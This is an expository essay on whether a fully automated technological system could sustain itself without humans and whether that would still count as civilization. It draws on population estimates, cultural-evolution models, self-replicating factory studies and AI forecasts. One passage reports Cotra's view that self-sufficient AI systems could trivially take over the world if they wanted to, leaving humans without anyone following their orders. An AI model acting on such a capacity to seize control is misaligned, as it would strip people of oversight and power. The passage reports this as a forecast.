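# Whether a self-sustaining technological civilization would still need humans, and what it would mean to preserve civilization

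## The question and the two disputes inside it

An industrial civilization needs many people to mine ores, staff power plants, repair machines and train new workers. Progress in artificial intelligence and robotics has raised the possibility that machines could take over all of this work. A self-sustaining technology would be a technological system that maintains, repairs, replaces and powers itself with no human labour, physical or mental. People disagree about whether such a system can exist. They also disagree about whether a world that ran on one, with the humans gone, would still contain a civilization, and whether that civilization would be ours.

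Suppose that every human dies tonight, but the power plants, mines and chip factories keep running, and machines in the laboratories keep doing experiments that make next year's chips better than this year's. The two disputes are over how many humans that world needed and whether civilization survived.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, turns much the same scenario into a forecasting question. She asks when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and supporting industry that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Her definition doesn't address whether the result would be a civilization, but others do. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that could continue civilization on its own if all humans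 vanished, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*. Anyone who accepts this definition of a capability also accepts that what the machines would continue is civilization.

Whether the number of humans needed can reach zero is a factual dispute, and the people in it treat it as one. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, has a median estimate of fifty years and gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They mostly agree on what to watch, namely how good robotic hands get, how many humanoid robots factories produce and how often the robots break. Each also named developments that would change the forecast.

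Observations of that kind could not settle whether civilization had survived. Two people could agree on every fact about the power plants and mines and still disagree about whether they were looking at a civilization or only at what one had left behind. Their dispute is conceptual, or perhaps about values, so more dexterous robots would not resolve it.

A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other. *What Is a Civilization, Anyway?*, by the historian Cynthia Stokes Brown, recommends that teachers define civilizations as "a specific type of human community". Someone who accepts both this definition and Cotra's forecast expects the number to reach zero, but also holds that no civilization is left when the last human dies, however well the machines work.

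It is equally coherent to hold the opposite pair of views, that machines will not manage alone within any period worth planning for, but that if they ever did, they would be our heirs and their civilization a continuation of ours. A reader could take both views from *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024). The paper argues that intelligence is distinct from the ability to keep going in the physical world, lists 21 technologies that this ability would require, and concludes that complete self-sustainability could be more than a century away. The estimate is rough, because it comes from asking language models to rate the difficulty of each technology on a five-level scale, where the top level means that a solution may take over a century. The paper also mentions in passing, without arguing for it, the idea of AI systems as successors to humanity.

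### Four ways to need humans

The word "need" can mean several things here. A technological system can need humans as labour, to do physical or mental work without which it stops. It can need them as the source of its goals, since there is no point in mining copper unless somebody wants it. It can need them as beneficiaries, the people the work is for. A hospital without patients may still function perfectly, but it has nobody to treat. And a civilization may need humans as part of what it is, as a choir needs singers. Loudspeakers would not be a choir even if they produced the same sound, though some listeners would not care about the difference.

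Lee describes a society that would need humans for their labour but not to set its goals. An AI model would make all the high-level decisions, and humans wearing cameras and earpieces would do exactly as it told them. Lee thinks such a society could exist perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything that people can. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The opposite case is a fully automated economy that takes orders from a handful of owners. It needs no human labour at all, but it would have nothing to do without the owners.

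Human societies divided these parts among different people long ago. *The Urban Revolution* (Childe, 1950) describes the cities of ancient Sumer, where peasants grew the food, priests and officials exempt from manual work did the planning, and the surplus officially went to a god. Childe, an archaeologist, calls this god "an imaginary deity", so the economy's nominal beneficiary did not exist, but real people did the work, made the decisions and ate the grain. No society has yet had to ask what happens if humans stop playing one of these parts altogether.

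A civilization that needed no human labour might still need humans in the other three ways. In a later post, Cotra describes a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal whose achievement an alien could check, such as launching something into space, mining ore or terraforming a planet. Her restriction to checkable goals matters because the alien could confirm that the machines had mined the ore, but could not tell from the ore whether any human had asked for it or was better off for it, let alone whether the place was a civilization.

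The needs may still be causally linked. Cotra adds that by then AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to, and people whose labour was no longer useful might soon have nobody following their orders either. But that is a further forecast about power and what the AI systems would want, and someone could reject it while accepting that human labour would no longer be needed.

### Running, replacing and extending

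Even as a claim about labour alone, "no humans needed" can be stronger or weaker, depending on what the system has to do without them. When the science-fiction writer Charles Stross asked in 2010 how many people a technological civilization requires, he meant the number needed "to maintain (not necessarily to extend)" the present level. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, treats this as a steady-state question. Cotra's standard is higher because it requires the AI population to keep growing.

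The least demanding requirement is to run unattended for a while. Any system with fuel, spare parts and some luck can do this, though perhaps not for long. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) quotes Stanley Casson's eyewitness account of Istanbul in 1918, after the Turkish government had stopped functioning. The electricity was intermittent, trams stood abandoned in the roads, no trains ran, the drains had failed and the water was unsafe. Casson attributed this to about three weeks' neglect by the civil authorities. His account gives some idea of how quickly a city can run down without upkeep, but it is an imperfect test. Istanbul had lost organised upkeep but still had its inhabitants, and a capital at the end of a lost war may already have been in poor repair.

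Replacing parts indefinitely is much harder, because the machines that make the parts wear out too, and so do the machines that make those machines. Yamakawa's list treats repair, replacement and self-copying as separate abilities. A system that can repair its own damage may still be unable to replace hardware at the end of its life, which would require keeping semiconductor factories running, and a system that can do both may be unable to build a complete copy of itself. A useful concept here is closure, the degree to which a productive system makes its own inputs, whether materials, parts, energy or information. A system that makes 99 per cent of its inputs can look self-sustaining for years while it draws on a stockpile of the rest, but if the missing 1 per cent is essential, the system stops when the stockpile runs out.

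Over long periods, maintaining technology is hard to separate from extending it, in the sense of inventing what did not exist before, because the surroundings change. Tainter summarises one account of how agriculture declined among the Chimu of coastal Peru. Movements of the earth's crust tilted and raised the land, the rivers cut deeper into it and the water table fell. Farmers moved their canal intakes upstream and relied more on sunken gardens, but the land they could water kept shrinking. They would presumably have failed sooner if they had only been able to repair their existing canals. A machine system that lasted indefinitely would therefore need some capacity to find new methods. It might still be unable to push science past the frontier that humans had reached, and somebody could reasonably expect machines to keep the technology of 2026 going for centuries while doubting that they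 would ever make a fundamental discovery.

### How archaeologists define civilization and collapse

According to National Geographic, most historians, anthropologists and archaeologists now find the word "civilization" problematic, because people have used it to rank some societies above others. Tainter mostly avoids it for a similar reason, and also because its definitions tend to be vague. The existing definitions were meant to distinguish human societies from one another, not to address the night in the thought experiment.

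Childe's is the best known. He wanted criteria by which an excavator could tell the earliest cities from villages, and later scholars, for example in *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution*, have read his ten traits as the marks of civilization itself. They are:

- settlements larger and denser than any before;
- full-time specialists who grow no food;
- a tithe or tax that concentrates the farmers' surplus;
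- monumental public buildings;
- a ruling class;
- writing and numerals;
- exact sciences such as arithmetic, geometry and astronomy;
- sophisticated art by full-time artists;
- regular long-distance trade in raw materials;
- a state to which people belong by residence and no longer by kinship.

Some of these traits describe people (how many live together, who feeds whom), some institutions (the tax, the rulers, the state) and some know-how. The world in the thought experiment keeps all the know-how. It also has specialists of a kind, and raw materials still travel long distances. It has no residents or rulers, unless machines can count as either.

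Counting how many of Childe's ten criteria survive would not help much, because he arrived at them by comparing known cases and keeping what they had in common. The Maya built cities without metallurgy, the plough or the wheel, and Childe remarks that including them leaves a substantially reduced and impoverished definition. Including a city of machines would shrink the list again, but people disagree about whether to include it, and they would have to decide that before drawing up any list.

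Brown's article also raises this difficulty. She reduces the marks of civilization to six (surplus food, dense population, social ranks, coerced tribute, states and accumulated learning) and then compares human societies with those of ants, which have castes, warriors and, among leafcutters, a form of farming. Her definition excludes ant colonies because it starts from a human community, though they would probably fail anyway because they lack accumulated learning. Machines that had inherited every library would meet that criterion, and the definition would exclude them only because they are not human.

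Tainter defines a civilization more abstractly, as "the cultural system of a complex society". He takes complexity to depend on a society's size, the number of distinct parts and specialised roles it has, and how it organises them into a working whole. He defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", where rapid means within a few decades and established means having lasted more than a generation or two. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) still starts from this definition.

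Elsewhere in the book Tainter describes what happens in a collapse a little differently: the "overarching structure that provides support services to the population loses capability or disappears entirely". For Rome or the Maya the two descriptions amount to the same thing. In the thought experiment they lead to opposite verdicts. Every class, office and allegiance among humans disappears overnight, about as rapid a loss of sociopolitical complexity as anyone could devise. The structure that provides the services has meanwhile lost no capability at all, and what has gone is the population. (One could avoid the conflict by counting the machines' roles as social roles, but then one has already decided that the machines make up a society.)

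Neither Childe nor Tainter had reason to settle this, since people, institutions and know-how tended to decline together in the societies they studied. Tainter writes that after a collapse, population usually drops steeply, monumental building largely stops, and literacy shrinks or vanishes. The drop in population may partly explain the loss of know-how. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) connects Stross's question with the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's hypothesis that the know-how a society can keep depends on the size of its population, though he cautions that the argument seems to rest more on modelling than on empirical evidence.

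The three have not always survived together. Populations have often outlived their states, and know-how has outlived its makers. Childe points out that we still use the Egyptians' calendar and the Sumerians' division of the day into hours. But each time, other people took over the know-how. Archaeologists have never found a city that kept records and worked metal after its last inhabitant had left, so nobody needed a definition of civilization that covered one.

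### Five views

The factual dispute has two main positions. The zero view is that once technology is self-sustaining, production and discovery need no humans, and that this state is within reach. The remainder view is that automation lowers the number of humans a technological system needs but leaves some indispensable, for a long time or permanently.

The conceptual dispute has three main views. The function view is that civilization survives if its knowledge, production and discovery continue, whoever or whatever carries them on. The people view is that civilization survives only if human beings go on living it. The conditional view is that a machine civilization preserves what matters only if the machines have certain minds, lives or values. This last view brings a question of fact back into the conceptual dispute, because people who agree on what a machine would have to be like could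 still be wrong about whether any given machine is like that.

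## How many people an industrial civilization needs today

Nobody knows precisely how many people an industrial civilization needs today, though the zero view and the remainder view are both claims about how far that number can fall. When Stross posed the question in 2010, he estimated that the number was between 100 million and one billion.

He reached the upper figure by adding up the populations of the places that then made up the industrial economy: the United States, Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He left out most of China because more than half of its people still lived by farming. The lower figure rests on a rough idea of how many specialities there are. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he guesses that the specialities in civil aviation alone may take half a million people. Others have to extract and process raw materials,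 from crude oil to the rare earths yttrium and lanthanum, and universities have to keep training replacements for small groups of experts. Two hundred sectors the size of civil aviation would need 100 million workers, as many people as the lower figure allows in total, including children.

Stross also gives a hypothetical example of a niche that needs only 500 people but has to train 20 new ones every year to keep going, which implies a career of 25 years. Nobody has counted the niches, but suppose for illustration that there are 10,000 of this size. They would employ 5 million specialists and take in 200,000 trainees a year. If training lasted five years, a million people would be in training at any time. These figures leave out the teachers, the trainees who drop out, the farmers, the people who look after the sick and the old, and the children from whom the next trainees will come.

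Five million is a twentieth of Stross's lower bound. Perhaps the other 95 million are the farmers, carers and children, there are far more than 10,000 niches, or 100 million is too high. We can't tell which from this arithmetic, but it does explain why the number of people needed would not fall in proportion to the population. A country with a tenth of the population needs fewer pilots and nurses, because it has fewer passengers and patients, but somebody still has to know how to design a jet engine. The 20 trainees a year are needed only because human experts retire, die or change jobs.

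Stross thinks a smaller society could not make do with simpler things if it wanted to keep the present level of technology. In the longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he compares an early nineteenth-century sailing ship, whose crew could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, with an airliner, whose crew cannot. Cars, phones and aircraft have become safer and cheaper to run by accumulating complexity that their users never see. Local mechanics and electricians can no longer do repairs that they once could.

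In Yet another weird SF fan's *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?* (2010), a mathematician objected that the relevant population is the one needed to sustain 1960s technology, which he suspected was much lower. Stross had been thinking about colonies on Mars, and the mathematician suggested that early colonists could use computers with ferrite-core memory (small magnetic rings in place of chips) and import whatever was too hard to make, since microchips are light and the rarest specialists are few. This is a sensible way to plan a colony, but it changes the question by lowering the level of technology to be kept and letting the colony rely on Earth for the hardest parts. A commenter on the same post asked why a colony should be autonomous at all, when Scotland isn't, but civilization as a whole has to be autonomous because it has nobody outside to trade with.

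### Why a billion is enough but may not be the minimum

Cowen told Stross that a world of one billion people, mostly from the richer countries, would leave those people about 15 per cent poorer than they were at the time, which he called a seat-of-the-pants estimate. He reasoned that even very poor countries supply commodities and buy exports, which allows more specialisation and larger-scale production. He added that if the world shrank but kept its existing proportions of rich and poor, it would take many more than a billion people to maintain living standards, or even to come within 15 per cent of them. The estimate also depends on what happens to the emptied land. Cowen assumed that a country such as Nigeria would still have a government and perhaps five million poor citizens, rather than becoming vacant territory for others to mine.

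Cowen was estimating a loss of income, though, and a society can become 15 per cent poorer without losing a single technology.

In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2025) discusses falling birth rates using projections from Dean Spears, co-author of *After the Spike*. In these projections, the world's population halves each century after 2100 and reaches one billion around 2400. Quiggin argues that one billion people would be enough, because in the second half of the twentieth century the industrial democracies of the OECD produced nearly everything a modern economy requires, apart from some raw materials bought from poorer countries. Their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980.

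He then makes a second calculation, starting from the United States. He puts its population at 400 million (generous, since the actual figure is about 340 million) and notes that trade accounts for only about 20 per cent of its output. He supposes that another 100 million people abroad produce what Americans import, and that those people employ 100 million more in their own countries. Together, these 600 million people supply their own food and manufactured goods, most of the world's information technology and a steady flow of scientific discoveries. Quiggin's estimate therefore covers extending technology as well as maintaining it, which is more than Stross asked for.

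The weak step in Quiggin's estimate is inferring the number of people behind imports from the value of those imports. Yttrium would hardly show up in American trade statistics, but some products can't be made without it, and the people who mine and refine it depend on equipment from elsewhere. Quiggin's extra 200 million people may well be enough to cover such dependencies, but he doesn't trace the supply chains to check.

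The OECD's history shows that about a billion people were enough, at least for the technology of 1980 and with some help from miners and growers elsewhere. It doesn't show that 900 million or 90 million would have been too few, because the OECD countries were never trying to get by with as few people as possible. They had rival car makers, rival airlines and many jobs that a smaller society could have dropped. Quiggin calls the OECD's population an upper bound on the number needed. To find the minimum, somebody would have to reduce the population until production failed, or list every necessary job and work out the smallest workforce that could do them all and train its successors. Nobody has done either, so Stross's 100 million is also a guess, though a reasoned one.

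Other people's guesses vary enormously because there is so little to constrain them. One reader of Quiggin's post thought that 500,000 to a million people could support a self-sufficient advanced civilization, given the right automation and small-scale manufacturing. In the comments on Farrell's post about Stross, one reader put the number below a thousand, by analogy with the staff of a small university without its arts faculty. Another replied that a half-decent car industry alone requires a society of at least tens of millions. Estimates range from under a thousand to a billion, a factor of more than a million, and no measurement rules out anything but the extremes.

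### How small populations lose skills

Stross's argument is about having enough people to fill every job, but a small population may fill a job and still get worse at it over the generations. The usual example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items at the time of European contact. People on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

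Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 in layers from 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago onward. Fish bones also disappear from the island's archaeological record, though one archaeologist suspects that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

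Henrich explains the losses with a model of copying. Suppose that N people in each generation try to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most of them end up worse than their teacher. Call the typical shortfall α, and call the spread of the learners' results β. A few learners, by luck or experiment, end up better than the teacher, and the next generation copies the best of those. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail), the average skill z̄ changes in each generation by

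Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because the best of a thousand attempts is likely to be better than the best of ten. Skill accumulates when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that threshold, skill declines.

Maintaining a skill takes about 230 learners if α is six times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at contact, leaves out children, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and arrives at 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people who were unlikely to take up anything new. A group of that size would keep the easier of these two skills and lose the harder one. This fits the stone tools, which became somewhat finer while other technologies disappeared. But the ratios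 of six and eight are only illustrations, since Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool.

He also considers whether the Tasmanians gave up these things because they weren't worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder climate and had bows, nets, several kinds of barbed spear and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in touch with larger populations to the north.

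In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and the example. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available, and their simulations show no effect of population size when everyone copies a parent or the majority. They also hold that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also count eight studies that tested the effect of population size alongside at least one rival factor, such as environmental risk. Two of the eight found that larger populations had more complex tools.

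In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best expert only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. (This assumes that copying a parent involves no loss on average. If it were as error-prone as copying an expert, the threshold would rise.) They add that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group doesn't measure if the group is in regular contact with its neighbours. They also note that several laboratory experiments have found the predicted effect of group size. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

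The reply answers the objection about parents fairly well, but it does less to support the example, because the complaint about bone points remains unanswered. The model therefore describes one way a small, isolated population could lose skills, but whether any population has lost them that way is uncertain.

### Written records and small groups of experts

An industrial society differs from Tasmania in at least two ways, which have opposite effects. The first is specialisation. Vaesen and colleagues remark that specialists can learn harder skills because each practises only a few, but that specialisation also leaves fewer people from whom a newcomer can learn any one skill. Stross's niche of 500 experts is a smaller pool than Henrich's 800 Tasmanians, even if millions of other people live in the same society.

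The second difference is writing. The first commenter under Farrell's post objected that the Tasmania effect can happen only in a society without writing, and that a literate one can recover any skill as long as it keeps its records. In the model's terms, textbooks, drawings and measuring instruments all reduce α, the shortfall between learner and teacher. Even a modest reduction would greatly lower the number of learners required, N, because the model depends on N only through its logarithm. Lowering the ratio of α to β by 2.3 cuts the required N to a tenth.

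Other readers doubted that the records are good enough. Much of what an expert can do depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that practitioners have not written down and often cannot. One commenter described factories with identical plans and equipment but very different productivity, and claimed that restarting production of a major weapons system from its plans costs only slightly less than inventing it again. Another answered that people built every machine the first time without a manual, so rebuilding one with a manual can't be impossible. But as a third pointed out, the first builders of any machine worked among other experts and could buy everything else they needed, so they had only one new thing to work out at a time.

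These are blog comments, and the commenter gave no sources for the claims about the factories or the weapons. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both could accept that a society with working factories would recover a single lost speciality from its records, with some effort. A society that lost a thousand specialities at once would be much worse off, because each manual is written for people who still have the others. Quiggin, who also joined the discussion, thought manuals would at best give people a static set of technologies, but Stross asked for no more than that.

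### Survival of the species takes far fewer people

A "minimum viable population" is the smallest population that has a good chance of lasting for a stated period. For humans, it is far smaller than any of the figures above. The anthropologist Cameron Smith thinks a population in the low hundreds could probably survive for many centuries, as many have done (Live Science, *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*).

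The most exact figures come from studies of starships that would take many generations to arrive. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the star nearest the sun. A crew of 25 breeding pairs with inbreeding completely banned died out in about half of the runs, while a crew of 98 survived in all of them. *HERITAGE* (2017) reports an earlier calculation by the anthropologist John Moore that a voyage of only 200 years would need 150 to 180 people.

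The estimated crew is smaller for a voyage more than 30 times as long, probably in large part because of the rules the crew must follow. Marin and Beluffi's 98 people are 49 unrelated couples, and their descendants accept a yearly review of the ship's population and limits on how many children they have and with whom. A later study by Marin and colleagues favoured a starting crew of 500 as safer.

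*World ships* (2020) attributes some of the variation between such estimates to different ideas of how human populations behave, and considers even Moore's figures somewhat low. Groups of a few hundred people have survived on Earth, but they could always marry people from neighbouring groups. According to the paper, people look for an absolute minimum because spaceflight is expensive, so designers want to carry as little mass as possible. Smith also opposes planning around a minimum, comparing it to boarding an airliner with exactly enough fuel to reach the runway in New York.

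Survival here means that healthy descendants are still alive at the end. Marin and Beluffi judge success by the crew's genetic health, so a crew could succeed without being able to make a replacement for anything on board. Stross guesses that designing and building a single space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands. If he is right, the crew of 98 could sustain its population for 6,300 years but could not replace its own space suits. His lower bound for the population needed to maintain the industry that makes such things is about a million times the size of that crew.

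## The view that the number of humans needed falls to zero

The idea that machines might one day manage without people is almost as old as Darwinism. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life developing much faster than plants or animals, and predicted that they would eventually rule the world. But he thought they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors until they had reproductive organs of their own. If mankind ceased to exist before then, the machines would fare at least as badly as Britain would if it were isolated and all its animals died. Butler expected that people would be delighted to see two steam engines reproduce, but believed this was a long way off.

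His novel *Erewhon*, published nine years later, describes the steam engine as already having a reproductive system. No engine ever built another engine, but each of its parts has its own "special breeders", machines that make only that part. On this account, a complicated machine is more like a city than an animal. The comparison usefully shifts the question from the single machine to the whole industrial system. A chip factory can't copy itself any more than a steam engine can, but the world's industry regularly produces new chip factories, so far always with people working in it.

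In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) recounts that some people had thought this was a contradiction, because the machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts and following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back any that don't match the tape's instructions, and joins the rest into a second body. Then it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on. This avoids the regress because the tape has to describe only the body, and the machine can copy the tape without describing it. Von Neumann later proved rigorously that self-copying is possible in a world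 laid out like a checkerboard, in which each square has 29 possible states and responds only to its four neighbours.

The proof shows that self-copying is not contradictory, but the imaginary machine doesn't have to make its own parts. A self-copying machine is less impressive the more of the work somebody else has already done. Freitas and Gilbreath mention an extreme case, a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse.

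### Closure and the lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would mine the soil, extract the useful elements, make parts from them and use the parts to expand the factory, all under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported on the work, estimated that the seed could make about its own weight in machinery every year.

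They divided closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the system can handle materials in all the ways needed to build itself. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it can direct all of these processes. A lunar factory controlled by human operators on Earth could have the first two but would lack the third, however few operators it had. The system must also meet each requirement in sufficient quantity and fast enough. A factory that can make all its own bearings, but only half as fast as they wear out, will eventually stop.

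Adding a machine to make a missing part can create new gaps, because the machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary supposed that making each part in the design requires, on average, k further parts that the system doesn't yet have. If k is one or more, the parts list never ends and closure is impossible. If k is less than one, the list ends up 1/(1 − k) times as long as the original, which is twice as long when k is 0.5 and a hundred times as long when k is 0.99. Closure may therefore be possible in principle but require an enormous system. They noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

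One argument that full closure is possible is that it already exists. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes an engineer's remark that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, since otherwise there would be none. Critics had objected that this economy includes humans and would soon cease to exist if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine abolished ageing, an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. They add that a system that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. Both replies may be correct, but neither supports the view that no humans are needed, because both still leave people in the economy.

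Freitas and Merkle cite as evidence for information closure that computer viruses and artificial-life programs copy themselves with nobody directing them. But these programs depend on computers that people have built and keep supplied with power, much as von Neumann's machine depends on the sea of parts around it.

The NASA team's most concrete result is about the cost of the last few per cent. For each chemical element, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machinery:

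R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that extraction recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. Suppose, for example, that the machinery is 20 per cent silicon and 1 per cent copper. Lunar soil is about 20 per cent silicon, so each kilogram of machinery requires roughly one kilogram of soil for its silicon. The soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so the copper requires about 750 kilograms. The factory can extract both elements from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines the total.

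The team found that a factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Obtaining all of them took 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram for a lunar design that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements modelled on what American industry consumed. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest, called "vitamins", from Earth. This is sensible for a Moon base, but a civilization whose humans have all died would have no outside supplier. The calculation also covers only raw elements, and turning iron and chromium into a ball bearing takes many more steps.

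Freitas and Gilbreath's volume concludes that complete closure is achievable in principle. The team thought people were highly unlikely to disappear from industry on Earth in the near term, partly because some jobs would prove harder to automate than expected and partly because people might want to keep control of what the factories made. It considered full automation almost certain in the long term, but left open whether it would be economical. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) continues this work by treating closure as a constraint on a lunar machine's design, beginning with a list of the materials the Moon can supply.

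### Buterin's and Cotra's definitions

The lunar factory would still have needed people for new ideas, since the NASA team expected designers working remotely to develop improved versions. Buterin's and Cotra's more recent definitions exclude even these designers.

Buterin's test for artificial general intelligence is whether an AI could continue civilization without us. In ChainCatcher's account, the AI is given a robotic body. Buterin admits that whether an AI passes would be very hard to measure, but thinks the test captures the difference between a tool that relies on constant human input and a self-sufficient form of life. He reserves the term "superintelligence" for a later point, when human involvement no longer adds to productivity, as has happened in board games. Both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence scare him, and he would rather people built tools that make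 humans more intelligent.

Cotra acknowledges the similarity to her own definition of a self-sufficient AI population, but hers depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. If AI systems could run power stations but humans still ran them all, the systems might not be able to build enough robots to keep the grid running after everybody died. She thinks this difference matters little in practice, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own production as soon as they can.

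Just to keep running, a self-sufficient AI population would have to operate swarms of robots that repair and eventually replace its power plants, chips and data centres. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient and run more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. It would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, use lithography machines to make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

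Growing by several orders of magnitude would be harder still, because the AI systems would keep exhausting whatever they relied on. Cotra expects them to need new energy sources and raw materials, ways to handle the heat and pollution from their industry, and perhaps protection against geomagnetic storms. Meeting these needs would take science well beyond what humans have discovered. She speculates that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines, somewhat like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

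Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and that it is more likely than not to exist within ten. As an illustration of the second claim, she says that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems could probably go on living and growing for centuries. The forecast rests partly on her view that regulation, workplace culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. She describes this as an open research problem, and she and Lee disagree most about the speed of the physical side.

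### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Full automation" can mean very different things, so in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages by what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans in it stopped working.

So far, removing the people would always have cut output by 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming enormously more productive, but they would produce nothing without people, and we would starve as surely as our medieval ancestors would have. *Adequacy* is the first point at which the machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly. *Parity* comes when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage. A human paired with a chess program can still draw against another program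 by playing every move their own program chooses, but the human adds nothing to the play and still consumes food.

The stages apply to each sector separately. Cotra concentrates on AI research and on AI production, meaning everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would probably learn physical skills from far less data than present ones require. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other machines for it to control.

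The argument depends heavily on that last step. Learning quickly might let an AI system operate a lithography machine without much practice, but somebody or something still has to build it and the machines that make its parts. Cotra's research stages could all happen on schedule while closure in matter took much longer.

We might also fail to notice when AI reaches adequacy. Cotra thinks that AI agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of them might slowly make some progress over years. Nobody is likely to run the experiment, since no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it. She expects a similarly ambiguous period in production, when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether those people are indispensable.

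Adequacy isn't quite enough for self-sufficiency either. Machines that made replacements for 5 per cent of their equipment each year would count as adequate, but if 10 per cent wore out each year, they would still have less and less working equipment.

### When one missing task stops everything

Economists have a standard formula for how an economy's output depends on the tasks that go into it:

Y = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

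Y is total output. The tasks are spread along a line from 0 to 1, and i marks a position on it, so a stretch of length 0.01 contains 1 per cent of the tasks. xᵢ is the amount of task i done by people or machines. The integral sign means adding up over all the tasks. ρ (rho) describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At its maximum, 1, the tasks are interchangeable and only their total matters. The lower ρ is, the more output depends on every task being done.

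If ρ is below 0, every task is essential. Raising a number close to zero to a negative power gives a very large number, so the integral becomes infinite when a block of tasks of any positive width goes undone. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative, so it turns infinity into zero. If only humans can do the tasks in that block and there are no humans, Y is zero, no matter how much of everything else machines do.

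An example shows how this differs from a gradual decline. Suppose ρ is −1, machines do 99 per cent of the tasks, humans do the other 1 per cent, and each task is done at a level of 1, so output is 1. Cutting the human work to a tenth reduces output by only 8 per cent, but cutting it to a hundredth halves output, and cutting it to a thousandth leaves 9 per cent of the original output. Most of the people could therefore leave before output fell much. The human tasks also limit growth, because with human work held at 1, no amount of machinery can raise output above 100.

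The result is quite different when ρ is above 0. An undone task then adds nothing to the integral but doesn't ruin the rest. If ρ is 0.5, losing 1 per cent of the tasks costs about 2 per cent of output, and an economy could simply stop doing whatever only humans can do. (When ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes a kind of product, and an undone block again brings output to zero.)

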